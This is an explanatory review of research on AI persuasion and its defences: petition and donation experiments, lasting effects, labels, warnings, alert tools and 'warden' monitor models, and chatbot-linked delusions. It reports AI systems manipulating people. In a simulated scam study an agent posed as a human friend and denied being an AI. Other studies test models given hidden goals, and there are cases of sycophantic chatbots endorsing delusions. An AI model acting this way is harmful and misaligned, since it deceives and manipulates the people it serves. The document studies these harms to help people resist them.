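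In the last of their four experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and the chance to donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers or, in the control group, to an AI about something else. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for this charity in earlier years. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p, and Claude increased it by 21.3p, more than three times as much.

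The canvassers had to type, so they might still outperform the AI in person at the door. The stakes were also tiny, since giving away 20p of a bonus received a few minutes earlier is a much smaller commitment than setting up a monthly payment.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) examined whether AI could persuade people to sign petitions under their own names. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, took part in the study. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models argued for real petitions on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs, in conversations that lasted seven minutes on average. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate page and entered their name and email address.

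The AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The second result means that about 20 more people in every hundred signed than in the control group, which is different from a 20-point shift on an opinion scale.

Models that concentrated on facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. The gain was 21.2 points for models that helped people plan exactly when and how they would act, and 23.7 points for models that could mix all the tactics. Across models and instructions, the researchers found no correlation between changing opinions and getting signatures, but they had only 15 combinations to compare in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate one.

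Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Someone who already agrees with a cause may therefore feel in no danger of being persuaded and still end up signing or paying.

Short answers with few facts are unlikely to protect people much against this. A more direct rule would be never to sign, pay or install anything during the conversation in which the chatbot suggests it. No one has tested that rule, but in all these experiments people acted within minutes of talking to the AI. When the researchers offered the donors another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect.

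### What remains months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the three opinion experiments to rate the same policies again, and 2,782 did. Most had held their conversations about ten months earlier, and some about five.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation (pp) | Effect 5 to 10 months later (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 |

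At the follow-up, about a seventh of the AI's effect remained, and the humans' effect could not be distinguished from zero. The team had not preregistered the follow-up, so it is weaker evidence than the main results, but the AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points persisted when the researchers accounted for people who did not come back.

Earlier studies had measured persuasion again after one month. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained at that point. Together, the results suggest that most of the effect disappears within weeks and the rest fades slowly, although the studies used different models and issues.

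This is fairly reassuring about single conversations. A person who argues with a chatbot about rent control once and never returns to the subject will probably be within a couple of points of their old opinion by the following year. The danger is deciding something in the first few days after the conversation. A person about to vote, sign a contract or answer a family member's ultimatum could wait a few weeks if possible.

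The evidence is less reassuring for daily use. The effect of repeated conversations is still unknown, but a rough calculation shows how much it could matter. Suppose a chatbot always argues the same side of one issue, a conversation moves the user by 12.9 points, and 40% of any shift survives each month.

| Pattern of use | Shift just before the next conversation (pp) | Shift just after it (pp) |
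|---|---|---|
| Monthly, and each conversation only restores the first effect | 0.4 × 12.9 = 5.2 | 12.9 |
| Monthly, and each conversation adds a full new effect | 0.4 × 21.5 = 8.6 | 8.6 + 12.9 = 21.5 |

In the first row, the effects don't build up, but the user still never drops back to the 1.9 points that remain long after a single conversation. Daily conversations would keep the user close to 12.9 points. The second row can't hold for daily use, because eight conversations would move a person across the entire 100-point scale. The truth is probably nearer the first row, where regular conversations still matter more than a single one.

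Cutting down on all chatbot use is a broader precaution than necessary, because help with spreadsheets and recipes doesn't sway users' opinions. It would make more sense to avoid repeatedly asking the same chatbot about the same contested question.

Repeated use may also change how people treat the advice. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Participants gradually felt closer to it, thought it more competent and became more willing to take its advice, though the changes were small. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how much of the change the chatbot caused.

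In two of the three groups, people also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If that lasts, it matters more than a change of a few points in closeness, because those are the people most likely to notice that a chatbot has misled someone.

### Why earlier studies found less

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of seven studies with 17,422 participants and found AI and humans about equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, which could easily be chance. If people's ratings typically spread about 25 points around the average, that would be half a point on a 0 to 100 scale.

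The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models tested ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More than half of the comparisons used a single written message, so the AI had no chance to answer objections. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with the model was more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

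Results also varied across the seven studies by much more than chance would explain. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation by model, topic and format, but they had only 12 results to work with. Their combined analysis implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4 with other factors equal, which is a good reason not to rely on it, and they warn against doing so themselves. The meta-analysis is a fair summary of older systems, mostly writing single messages, but it should not reassure anyone about long conversations with current models.

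An experiment on real elections found smaller effects than the policy studies did. Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) had AI models argue for a candidate in the 2024 US presidential election and then in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the US effect at around 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale, with about a third of it left a month later. They compare this with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one point.

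The shifts differ widely between countries. Science News reports that supporters of Kamala Harris moved almost 4 points towards Donald Trump after about six minutes with a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump supporters moved about 2.3 points the other way. In Canada and Poland, people moved roughly 10 points towards the candidate they had liked less. A similar experiment in Massachusetts on legalising psychedelic drugs also produced shifts of 10 points or more.

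The results fit the idea that AI persuades people least when their opinions are already settled, although the experiments did not test this directly by comparing settled and unsettled opinions. By 2024, Americans had heard about Trump for years, but few had thought much about psychedelics. The US chatbots seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. Voters may have more reason to be careful when they discuss a minor ballot question or a little-known local candidate with a chatbot.

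The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study. Knowing this evidently didn't cancel the effect. The study had no comparison group of unsuspecting voters, so we can't tell whether it reduced the effect.

### A week of friendly messages

All the persuaders described so far argued for something from the start, but fraudsters often befriend their targets first. In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks or months winning someone's affection by text before steering them towards a fake investment.

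Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated the friendly stage of an investment scam. The researchers told volunteers they would chat with two people for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, but one of the two was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the scam's fake investment platform. The AI got 46% of volunteers to agree, and the human partners got 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it most of their messages.

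Only 22 people finished the study, so the percentages represent about ten people against four. The two partners recommended different apps and gave different reasons, which could explain part of the gap. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and real scammers have far more practice. The number of people who agree to a free app is also a poor guide to how many would hand over their savings. The study is good evidence that an AI can keep up a believable friendship for a week, but it doesn't reliably show how much better the AI is than a human.

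The study exposes a gap in the advice about short answers, because the AI's messages were deliberately brief, usually 10 to 30 words, and it had no policy facts to list. Volunteers described it as attentive and a good listener. Some suspected at times that they were talking to a machine, but nearly all of those decided they weren't. One asked the AI directly and believed its denial. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it, but by then it was too late to help them.

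Limits on the length of a message or the number of facts in it do not help with an online friend one has never met. The friend's eventual requests are a better warning sign, especially any involving money or software, however kind the friend has been.

### Personal information

The evidence is mixed on whether AI is more persuasive when it uses people's personal data, and the largest study found very little effect. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's starting opinions and their reasons for them, and in some versions also their age, politics and other personal details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point. Argyle and colleagues also found no clear gain from tailoring messages to the recipient.

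Other results suggest that personalisation helps. The best-known comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the only one of the seven studies in the meta-analysis to test personalisation. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beat human debaters in that study when it had demographic information about the person it was talking to. It also mentions earlier work in which messages matched to people's personalities or values did better than generic ones.

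Results sometimes differ even within a single study. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in one experiment but not in another. In both, messages personalised for the wrong type of person did worse than generic ones, so personalising with poor data may be less persuasive than not personalising at all.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the results conflict because researchers use personal information in different ways. For example, a bank's chatbot could mention a customer's name and home town to get their attention, or infer that they are afraid of losing their job and base its argument on that fear. Both are personalisation, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect.

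Conversation may also make a profile less necessary. A person arguing with a chatbot about a new housing estate soon says they are worried about traffic, and the chatbot can answer that worry without knowing anything else about them. This would explain why extra data about people adds so little in studies where the AI can reply to what they say.

In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, some participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, some had one that knew their answers to a long questionnaire, and some had one with neither feature. Participants grew closer to the chatbot at the same rate in all three groups. At the start, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to take its advice. These findings weaken the case for turning off a chatbot's memory as a defence against persuasion.

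In a task at the end, people whose chatbot had remembered them accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions than people whose chatbot had not. The amount of personal information they shared also rose faster from day to day. Both findings come from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered, so they are more likely to be flukes. On this evidence, protecting privacy is a better reason to limit what a chatbot stores about people than avoiding persuasion.

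### Which conversations carry more risk

How strongly a chatbot persuades depends on the model as well as the conversation, and neither the model's name nor its size is a reliable guide to its persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. The two versions were about the same size, but the developer had changed the training that follows the initial stage. The researchers estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the initial training adds only 1.6 points. An update that keeps the model's name can therefore increase its persuasiveness more than a switch to a much bigger model would.

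Small models can be persuasive too. The researchers used a version of Llama small enough to run on a laptop. At each turn, it chose from at least 12 possible replies, using the one that a second model predicted would be most convincing. This raised its persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Avoiding the largest models therefore doesn't protect people from someone who has set up a small one to persuade them.

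| Feature of the conversation | Does it increase AI's influence? |
|---|---|
| Somebody has instructed or trained the model to persuade | Yes. The choice of instructions alone raised the effect by up to 27%, and training by up to 51% |
| Long, fast answers full of claims | Yes, for opinions. Much less clear for actions |
| A two-way conversation instead of one text to read | Probably, though the studies disagree |
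| A subject the user knows little about | Probably. AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more |
| A request to act on the spot | Yes, for small actions such as signing a petition |
| Friendly contact over several days | Possibly, but the scam study was very small |
| Returning to the same question every day | Unknown, and potentially important |
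| Personal data or memory | Not by much, on average |
| Stories and moral appeals instead of facts | Not shown for opinions |

Voice and video have also not been shown to increase the risk, although the experiments here all used text. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies of human persuasion in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than the same message in writing. They still list spoken conversation with AI as an open question, because rapport may matter more when people can hear each other. For now, staying with text is only a precaution, and someone who finds typing difficult has little reason to take it.

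## Experiments on what helps people resist AI persuasion

Researchers have tested several protections on people, from a one-line label to a second AI model that reads the conversation and privately advises the user. In most of these trials, every participant faces the same persuasive AI and only the protection differs, so a gap between the groups shows the protection's effect. Resistance helps only when the AI is misleading people, so it also matters whether a protection makes them reject sound advice.

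### Labels that identify an AI

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group read that an expert AI model had written the message, another read that a human policy expert had, and a third wasn't told who wrote it. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points.

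Nearly 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. But people can know who wrote an argument without finding a fault in it. Someone who reads that imported medicines are cheaper has the same reason to support importing them whether a person or a machine wrote the sentence. Gallegos and colleagues suspect that AI-written messages are especially hard to discredit with a label because the messages rely on evidence and logic. They expect labels to have a larger effect on personal, human-sounding appeals, which they didn't test.

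Labels didn't reduce persuasion in a live conversation either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. Support rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points when people saw an "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout it. At least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of those without a label wrongly remembered seeing one. The label gave people no new information, though EU law now requires chatbot providers to tell users they are talking to an AI.

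Earlier label experiments gave mixed results, partly because they measured different things. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the label said an AI wrote them. In another, people rated the AI as a less competent source but were just as willing to use its advice.

Labels may be more useful where people can't tell they are dealing with a machine, as in the week-long scam simulation by Gressel and colleagues, but a fraudster is unlikely to provide a label.

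### Warnings about the AI's aims

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a third group the same AI label along with the chatbot's instructions. These participants read which policy it would argue for, what method it would use and that it would try to hide its aim. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. The chatbot wasn't told which card each person had seen, so a change in its arguments can't explain the difference. People in this group also wrote slightly more messages than those without a label, so they didn't resist by leaving early.

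This kind of disclosure requires an honest operator. A campaign could describe its aims misleadingly, and a scammer wouldn't describe them at all. A general warning avoids this problem because anyone can give it without knowing who runs the chatbot.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a warning of this kind on 3,208 Americans in two preregistered studies. The warning explained in a few sentences that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked to GPT-4.1 about housing or to Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions. Those who had read the warning changed their answers 48% less than those who hadn't, an average difference of about 2 points on a 0 to 100 scale.

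Neither study had a control group that chatted about a neutral topic. The 48% is therefore a share of the total change in people's answers, some of which may be unrelated to persuasion. If so, the warning removed more than 48% of the persuasion itself.

In the second study, some participants also learned which side the AI would take, but this made no detectable difference. That helps ordinary users, who rarely know which way a chatbot leans but can still remind themselves that it may be giving them one side. However, participants read the warning just before a single conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that their own disclosure might become less effective as people get used to it, and the same could happen to a reminder that someone reads every day.

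### When a warning blocks good evidence

Some warnings also make people resist accurate information. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the consensus view among academic economists and was instructed to stay truthful. It was less persuasive when participants had first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed.

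The strongest version of this message cut persuasion by 28%. The share of people who entirely abandoned the misconception fell from 34% to 22%. Participants' general trust in AI also fell, whereas Orchinik and Rand found no clear drop in trust after their milder warning.

A plainer warning did less to block good evidence in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories that participants had named and explained themselves. Belief in those theories fell by 10.9 points in ordinary conversations and by 9.1 points when people were warned that the AI would try to change their minds. That difference could easily be due to chance. Because the warned group had only 132 people, the warning could have reduced the effect by a third without the experiment detecting it, but a reduction of more than half is very unlikely.

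The warning may have mattered so little because people seem to have responded to the AI's evidence, and a warning doesn't make good evidence weaker. In the same experiment, belief fell by only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, whereas roughly halving the length of its answers made no detectable difference.

The economics trial doesn't fit this explanation neatly, because its arguments were also truthful. But its warning gave people a partisan reason to reject the AI as well as a reason to be careful. The two trials also used different topics and models, so comparing them doesn't show which wording is best. For now, reminding people that "this may be only one side" looks safer than telling them "this AI is against people like you".

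### Flattery and shopping

Warnings have worked less well outside political argument. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Another version of the banner added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

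Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective. Neither detectably changed how sure people were that they had been in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, but Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels could give users a false sense of protection.

One explanation they offer is that flattery works by making people feel understood, and the banners didn't change that feeling. Another is that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Flattery also differs from political argument in that users have little desire to refute it. Someone who has just been told that they handled a family row well is unlikely to look for a counterargument. As a common-sense but untested precaution, they could describe the row without revealing which side is theirs, so that the chatbot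 can't flatter them by taking it.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found a similar failure in shopping. It covers two experiments with 2,012 participants and five frontier models. In one condition, people read that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products were labeled "Sponsored" throughout the session. This was not enough to protect people from the chatbot's steering. The paper suggests that they noticed which products were sponsored but did not connect this to the chatbot's arguments. For instance, a buyer might see the label on a vacuum cleaner and still take the chatbot's praise of its battery as neutral advice.

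### Arguing back

People may be easier to persuade when they think arguing is pointless. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but an AI wrote the replies for both groups. Participants who believed their partner was an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

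Participants in pilot studies rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many thought it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. When another person disagrees with us, we often want to win them over, so we rehearse our own reasons. Tomaino argues that this urge is weaker with an AI, which leaves people more open to its view.

These results are hard to reconcile with the label experiments, where naming an AI as the source had almost no effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite work in which dialogues were about equally persuasive whether people believed their partner was an AI or a human. The subject may matter, because people discussing exercise times have to supply their own reasons, while a conversation about policy can depend on facts that the AI supplies. Checking this guess would take an experiment with both kinds of subject.

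None of these studies told people to argue back and then measured whether it protected them. Three of them come close:

- After reading about the chatbot's aims, participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment reported more counterarguing, by about half a point on a 7-point scale. They reported it after giving their final opinion, so the arguing may not have caused the resistance.
- DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who had read the strongest bias warning wrote more and argued more. The warning may have caused both the arguing and the resistance, without one leading to the other.
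- Costello and colleagues presented some of their conversations as a debate with the AI. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 11.9 points, about as much as in ordinary conversations.

The debate result is the most discouraging, although the AI had the evidence on its side. Arguing gives a chatbot the chance to answer each objection. In a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, one tailored message from GPT-5.2 reduced belief by 11.8 points and a conversation reduced it by 14.6, though the difference could be due to chance. A cautious user could write down their objections and look up the answers elsewhere. This would keep the benefit of thinking of objections without giving the chatbot a chance to rebut them.

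### Training people in advance

In 1961 the psychologist William McGuire argued that exposure to a weakened form of an argument should help people resist the full-strength version later, much as a vaccine protects against disease. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes applying his theory to AI and cites a 2010 meta-analysis in which inoculation also protected people against arguments it hadn't covered. In a field experiment on YouTube, about 5.4 million users saw 90-second videos that demonstrated manipulation techniques such as scapegoating. This research shows that inoculation can work, but mostly against fixed messages, which can't adapt to a person's replies as a chatbot can.

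A more unusual kind of training has people play the part of a language model. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), participants spent about 15 minutes on a tutorial called LLMimic. They first predicted the next word in a text, then imitated model answers, and finally chose which of two answers would earn a higher reward. The tutorial also showed them how a model can learn stereotypes, emotional appeals and personalisation. The control group watched a video about the history of AI.

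Each of the 274 participants then met an AI that asked for a charity donation, asked for money without giving a specific cause, or recommended hotels. The tutorial lowered the odds of going along with the AI by 42%. Odds are the number of people who agree divided by the number who refuse, so if 50 out of 100 untrained people would say yes, 42% lower odds would mean about 37 out of 100 trained people saying yes. Because the study was small, the true figure could be anywhere from 26 to 49.

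Participants also knew the payments were imaginary, so some may have refused or agreed more readily than they would have with their own money.

LLMimic increased people's self-rated understanding of AI, but this didn't explain their resistance. Trust in AI, which fell about equally in both groups, didn't explain it either. The tutorial also reduced agreement in every scenario, including the request to donate to charity, so it may have made people resistant in general rather than better at spotting manipulation. Among those who agreed to pay, trained participants gave more to charity and less to the suspicious request, which is hopeful, but few people were in this group.

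### Alerts during the conversation

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, compared advance training with warnings that appear when something suspicious happens. The AI Watchdog is an animated dog beside the chat window. A separate AI model checks each reply for five patterns:

- flattery
- favouritism towards a brand
- claims to human experience
- topics slipped in without being requested
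- harmful suggestions

When it detects one, the dog barks and shows a short question about what the chatbot has just written.

In the trial, 150 people in five groups of 30 used a GPT-4o chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot's replies included ten such manipulations.

| Protection | How often people followed the manipulative advice |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
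| A briefing on the five patterns beforehand | 60.0% |
| The briefing, plus writing a manipulative message themselves | 59.3% |
| An alert they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| An alert they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the alert that people could dismiss had a clear effect, a reduction of 18 percentage points. The clearest example was a choice between two hotels, where half of the people without protection picked the lower-rated, more expensive one, compared with 13% of those who got this alert.

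The briefings may work too. Their results fell just short of statistical significance, and 30 people per group is too few to rule out a useful effect. The difference between the two kinds of alert could also be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that having to write a reply makes an alert less effective.

People hardly ever recognised the manipulation. They could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones, and the successful alert didn't increase flagging. Flattery was especially hard to spot. People flagged it 4% of the time and went along with it 77% of the time. This is a problem for advice to watch out for tricks. It also means that failing to notice manipulation in a conversation doesn't prove there was none.

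### Wardens

A warden is an AI model that reads a user's conversation with another model and privately warns the user of possible manipulation. It can't block or change the other model's messages, and the user can ignore its warnings.

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a warden on 120 people who each made four decisions with an AI's help, two with a model that had a hidden goal and two with an honest one. In conversations with the manipulative model, 65.4% of decisions matched its hidden goal without a warden, compared with 30.4% with one. Some users might have made the same choice without any pressure, so 65.4% overstates how often the model misled people. The reduction of 35 percentage points doesn't have this problem, because it compares people who faced the same choices.

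| Decision | Reduction in manipulation (pp) | What the warden did when the AI was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Which job candidate to hire | 19 (could be chance) | Often mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |
| How much file access to give a coding assistant | 39 | Led users to offer narrower access instead |
| Which strategy to present to a board | 38 | Moved users towards the better choice |
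| Which fund to invest in | 45 | Made some users too worried about the worst case |

Across the four decisions, users with a warden followed good advice 8.6 percentage points less often. This wasn't always a loss, because a user who sends a coding assistant two files instead of giving it access to a whole folder has arguably done better. In hiring, however, the warden protected users least and raised many false alarms.

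A warden may not have to be as capable as the model it monitors. In this trial, the warden, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was weaker than the manipulative model, Gemini 3 Flash. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran simulations in which AI models played the users. Manipulation succeeded 34.7% of the time without a warden, 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with a strong one.

However, simulated users predict real users' behavior poorly. Wachowiak and colleagues found that no single model predicted people's decisions well. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI reported success rates of up to 57% when it tested the suspicious money request on an AI. Only 32.4% of the people in Fan and colleagues' control group agreed to pay.

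### When a warden is worth having

A warden helps in manipulative conversations and does some harm in honest ones, so its value depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 conversations are manipulative.

- In those 20, the warden prevents 20 × 0.35 = 7 bad decisions.
- In the other 980, it makes people miss good advice about 980 × 0.086 = 84 times.

The warden would be worthwhile here only if falling for manipulation were at least 12 times as bad as missing good advice. More generally, if manipulation costs *k* times as much as a missed piece of good advice, a warden breaks even when the share of manipulative conversations is

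8.6 ÷ (8.6 + 35 × *k*).

| How much worse manipulation is | Share of conversations at which a warden breaks even |
|---|---|
| Equally bad (*k* = 1) | 8.6 ÷ 43.6 = about 20% |
| 10 times as bad | 8.6 ÷ 358.6 = about 2.4% |
| 100 times as bad | 8.6 ÷ 3,508.6 = about 0.25% |

These figures support using a warden selectively. Someone asking a familiar assistant which train to catch would probably lose more to false alarms than they gained. But there is good reason to use a warden when discussing a pension with an investment adviser who made contact uninvited, because manipulation is both more likely and more expensive in that case.

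The 8.6-point figure is uncertain because it comes from only about 240 honest conversations. If both errors are equally bad, a warden would break even at about 8% if the true figure were 3 points, and at 30% if it were 15 points. A warden with fewer false alarms would be useful in many more conversations, and Wachowiak and colleagues plan to develop one.

A warden also reduces privacy, since a second model has to read everything the user writes. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running the warden on the user's own device to limit this, and their finding about weaker wardens makes that more plausible. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a model with downloadable weights for the same reason, although they ran it on their own server in the trial.

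A user without a warden could paste a chatbot's advice into another model and ask what it leaves out. Unlike with the tested system, the user would have to suspect something first, and the AI Watchdog trial suggests that people rarely do.

### Newer models and longer use

Most of these protections faced older or smaller models, and every trial measured the result in the same session.

| Protection | Model that did the persuading | Length of contact |
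|---|---|---|
| AI label | GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Terra | One message, or a chat of 2 to 6 turns |
| Disclosure of the AI's aims | GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 to 6 turns |
| General warning | GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.5 | At least 3 exchanges |
| Warning about flattery | GPT-4o | 8 turns |
| Warning and "Sponsored" labels | Five frontier models | One shopping session |
| LLMimic | GPT-4o | 6 to 10 turns for the payment requests |
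| AI Watchdog | GPT-4o | 28 turns over two tasks |
| Warden | Gemini 3 Flash | 9 to 11 turns per decision |

Disclosure of aims and the general warning have the best evidence of working against recent models, and the general warning worked in studies with two different models. The trial with "Sponsored" labels used the frontier models of early 2026, but the protection failed. The results for LLMimic and AI Watchdog are less certain to carry over to newer models, because those studies used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Developers have since released stronger models than any in the table.

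The table doesn't include waiting before a decision because none of these trials tested it. The closest was the AI Watchdog alert that required a written reply, which delayed people only as long as it took to type one. The case for waiting is therefore still indirect and rests on the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that most of a conversation's effect fades with time. A simple direct test would have one group decide right after the conversation and another a week later.

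Protections could also become less effective with repeated use. In the group that could dismiss alerts, the AI Watchdog's model raised about four alerts per person at points where the researchers had planned no manipulation. People may tolerate that for one afternoon, but someone who sees several needless warnings a day could start dismissing all warnings unread, including those about real manipulation.

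## What has been observed outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, people choose what to discuss with a chatbot, stop when they are bored, and sometimes keep a conversation going for months, whereas participants in the experiments are paid to discuss a policy for a quarter of an hour. A few people have come to serious harm, but the shifts in public opinion that the experiments might lead one to expect have not appeared.

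The evidence for both observations is uneven. A doctor's account of one patient can show that something happened, but not how often it happens. A developer can use its usage data to count worrying conversations, but the count doesn't show what happened to the people in them. Few studies compare people whose chatbot tried to influence them with similar people whose chatbot didn't.

### Delusions after long conversations

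*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to a London hospital after a week without sleep. She was confused, heard the voices of ancestors and politicians, and had delusions of grandeur. Delusions are false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them, and are a common symptom of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. Her parents found thousands of messages on her phone that she had exchanged with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot had falsely assured her that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

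*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The paper includes excerpts from the conversations. Shah and Morrin don't consider the chatbot the primary cause of his illness.

The chat logs are good evidence that chatbots have endorsed delusions, but it is much harder to tell whether these patients would have become as ill without a chatbot. The girl also had a cold and a mild fever, and a substance had triggered the man's episode. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of research on patients who use language models, points out that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that such reports cannot show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

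People with psychosis have also built new technology into their delusions for over a century, according to another review, *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Some have believed that satellites or websites were controlling them. But unlike a satellite, a chatbot can agree with a delusion and add details to it, so the older cases don't show that chatbots are harmless.

The harm seems to develop gradually. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how to assess chatbots' safety, describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Each reply may look only slightly more indulgent than the last, so someone who checks only one reply could easily miss the problem.

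### How common such cases are

The best clinical figure comes from a large US medical centre. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. According to the notes, chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of these patients, or about one in 7,700.

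For 17 of the 28, this was their first psychotic episode, though 25 had a history of psychiatric medication. The researchers judged that the chatbot had mostly amplified existing symptoms. It seemed to have set off symptoms in someone previously healthy in only three cases.

Most of the cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That model was known for sycophancy, but chatbot use was also growing, and doctors may have become more likely to ask about it. The study can't separate these explanations for the timing.

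The count is probably too low, because it includes a case only if the patient sought treatment, the chatbot came up, and someone wrote it down. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that a similar search in Denmark found 38 patients with potentially harmful consequences of chatbot use, including 11 whose delusions had worsened. Aarhus University's *New research*, an article about the Danish study, describes the cases as only the tip of the iceberg.

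Developers see far more conversations than doctors do, but they know less about each user. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. That is 70,000 people for every 100 million users. Many of them might have been just as ill without ChatGPT, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed.

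Rare events are also hard to count, as OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* acknowledges. If a detection system wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000, the false alarms would come to 0.05% of users, which is most of the reported 0.07%.

Anthropic looked for a broader problem in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to identify conversations that could distort users' picture of reality, or lead them to judge or act against their own values. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* reports that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality.

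| Who counted | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients in mental health care whose notes link chatbot use to worse psychosis | 0.013% over more than three years |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | 0.07% in a given week |
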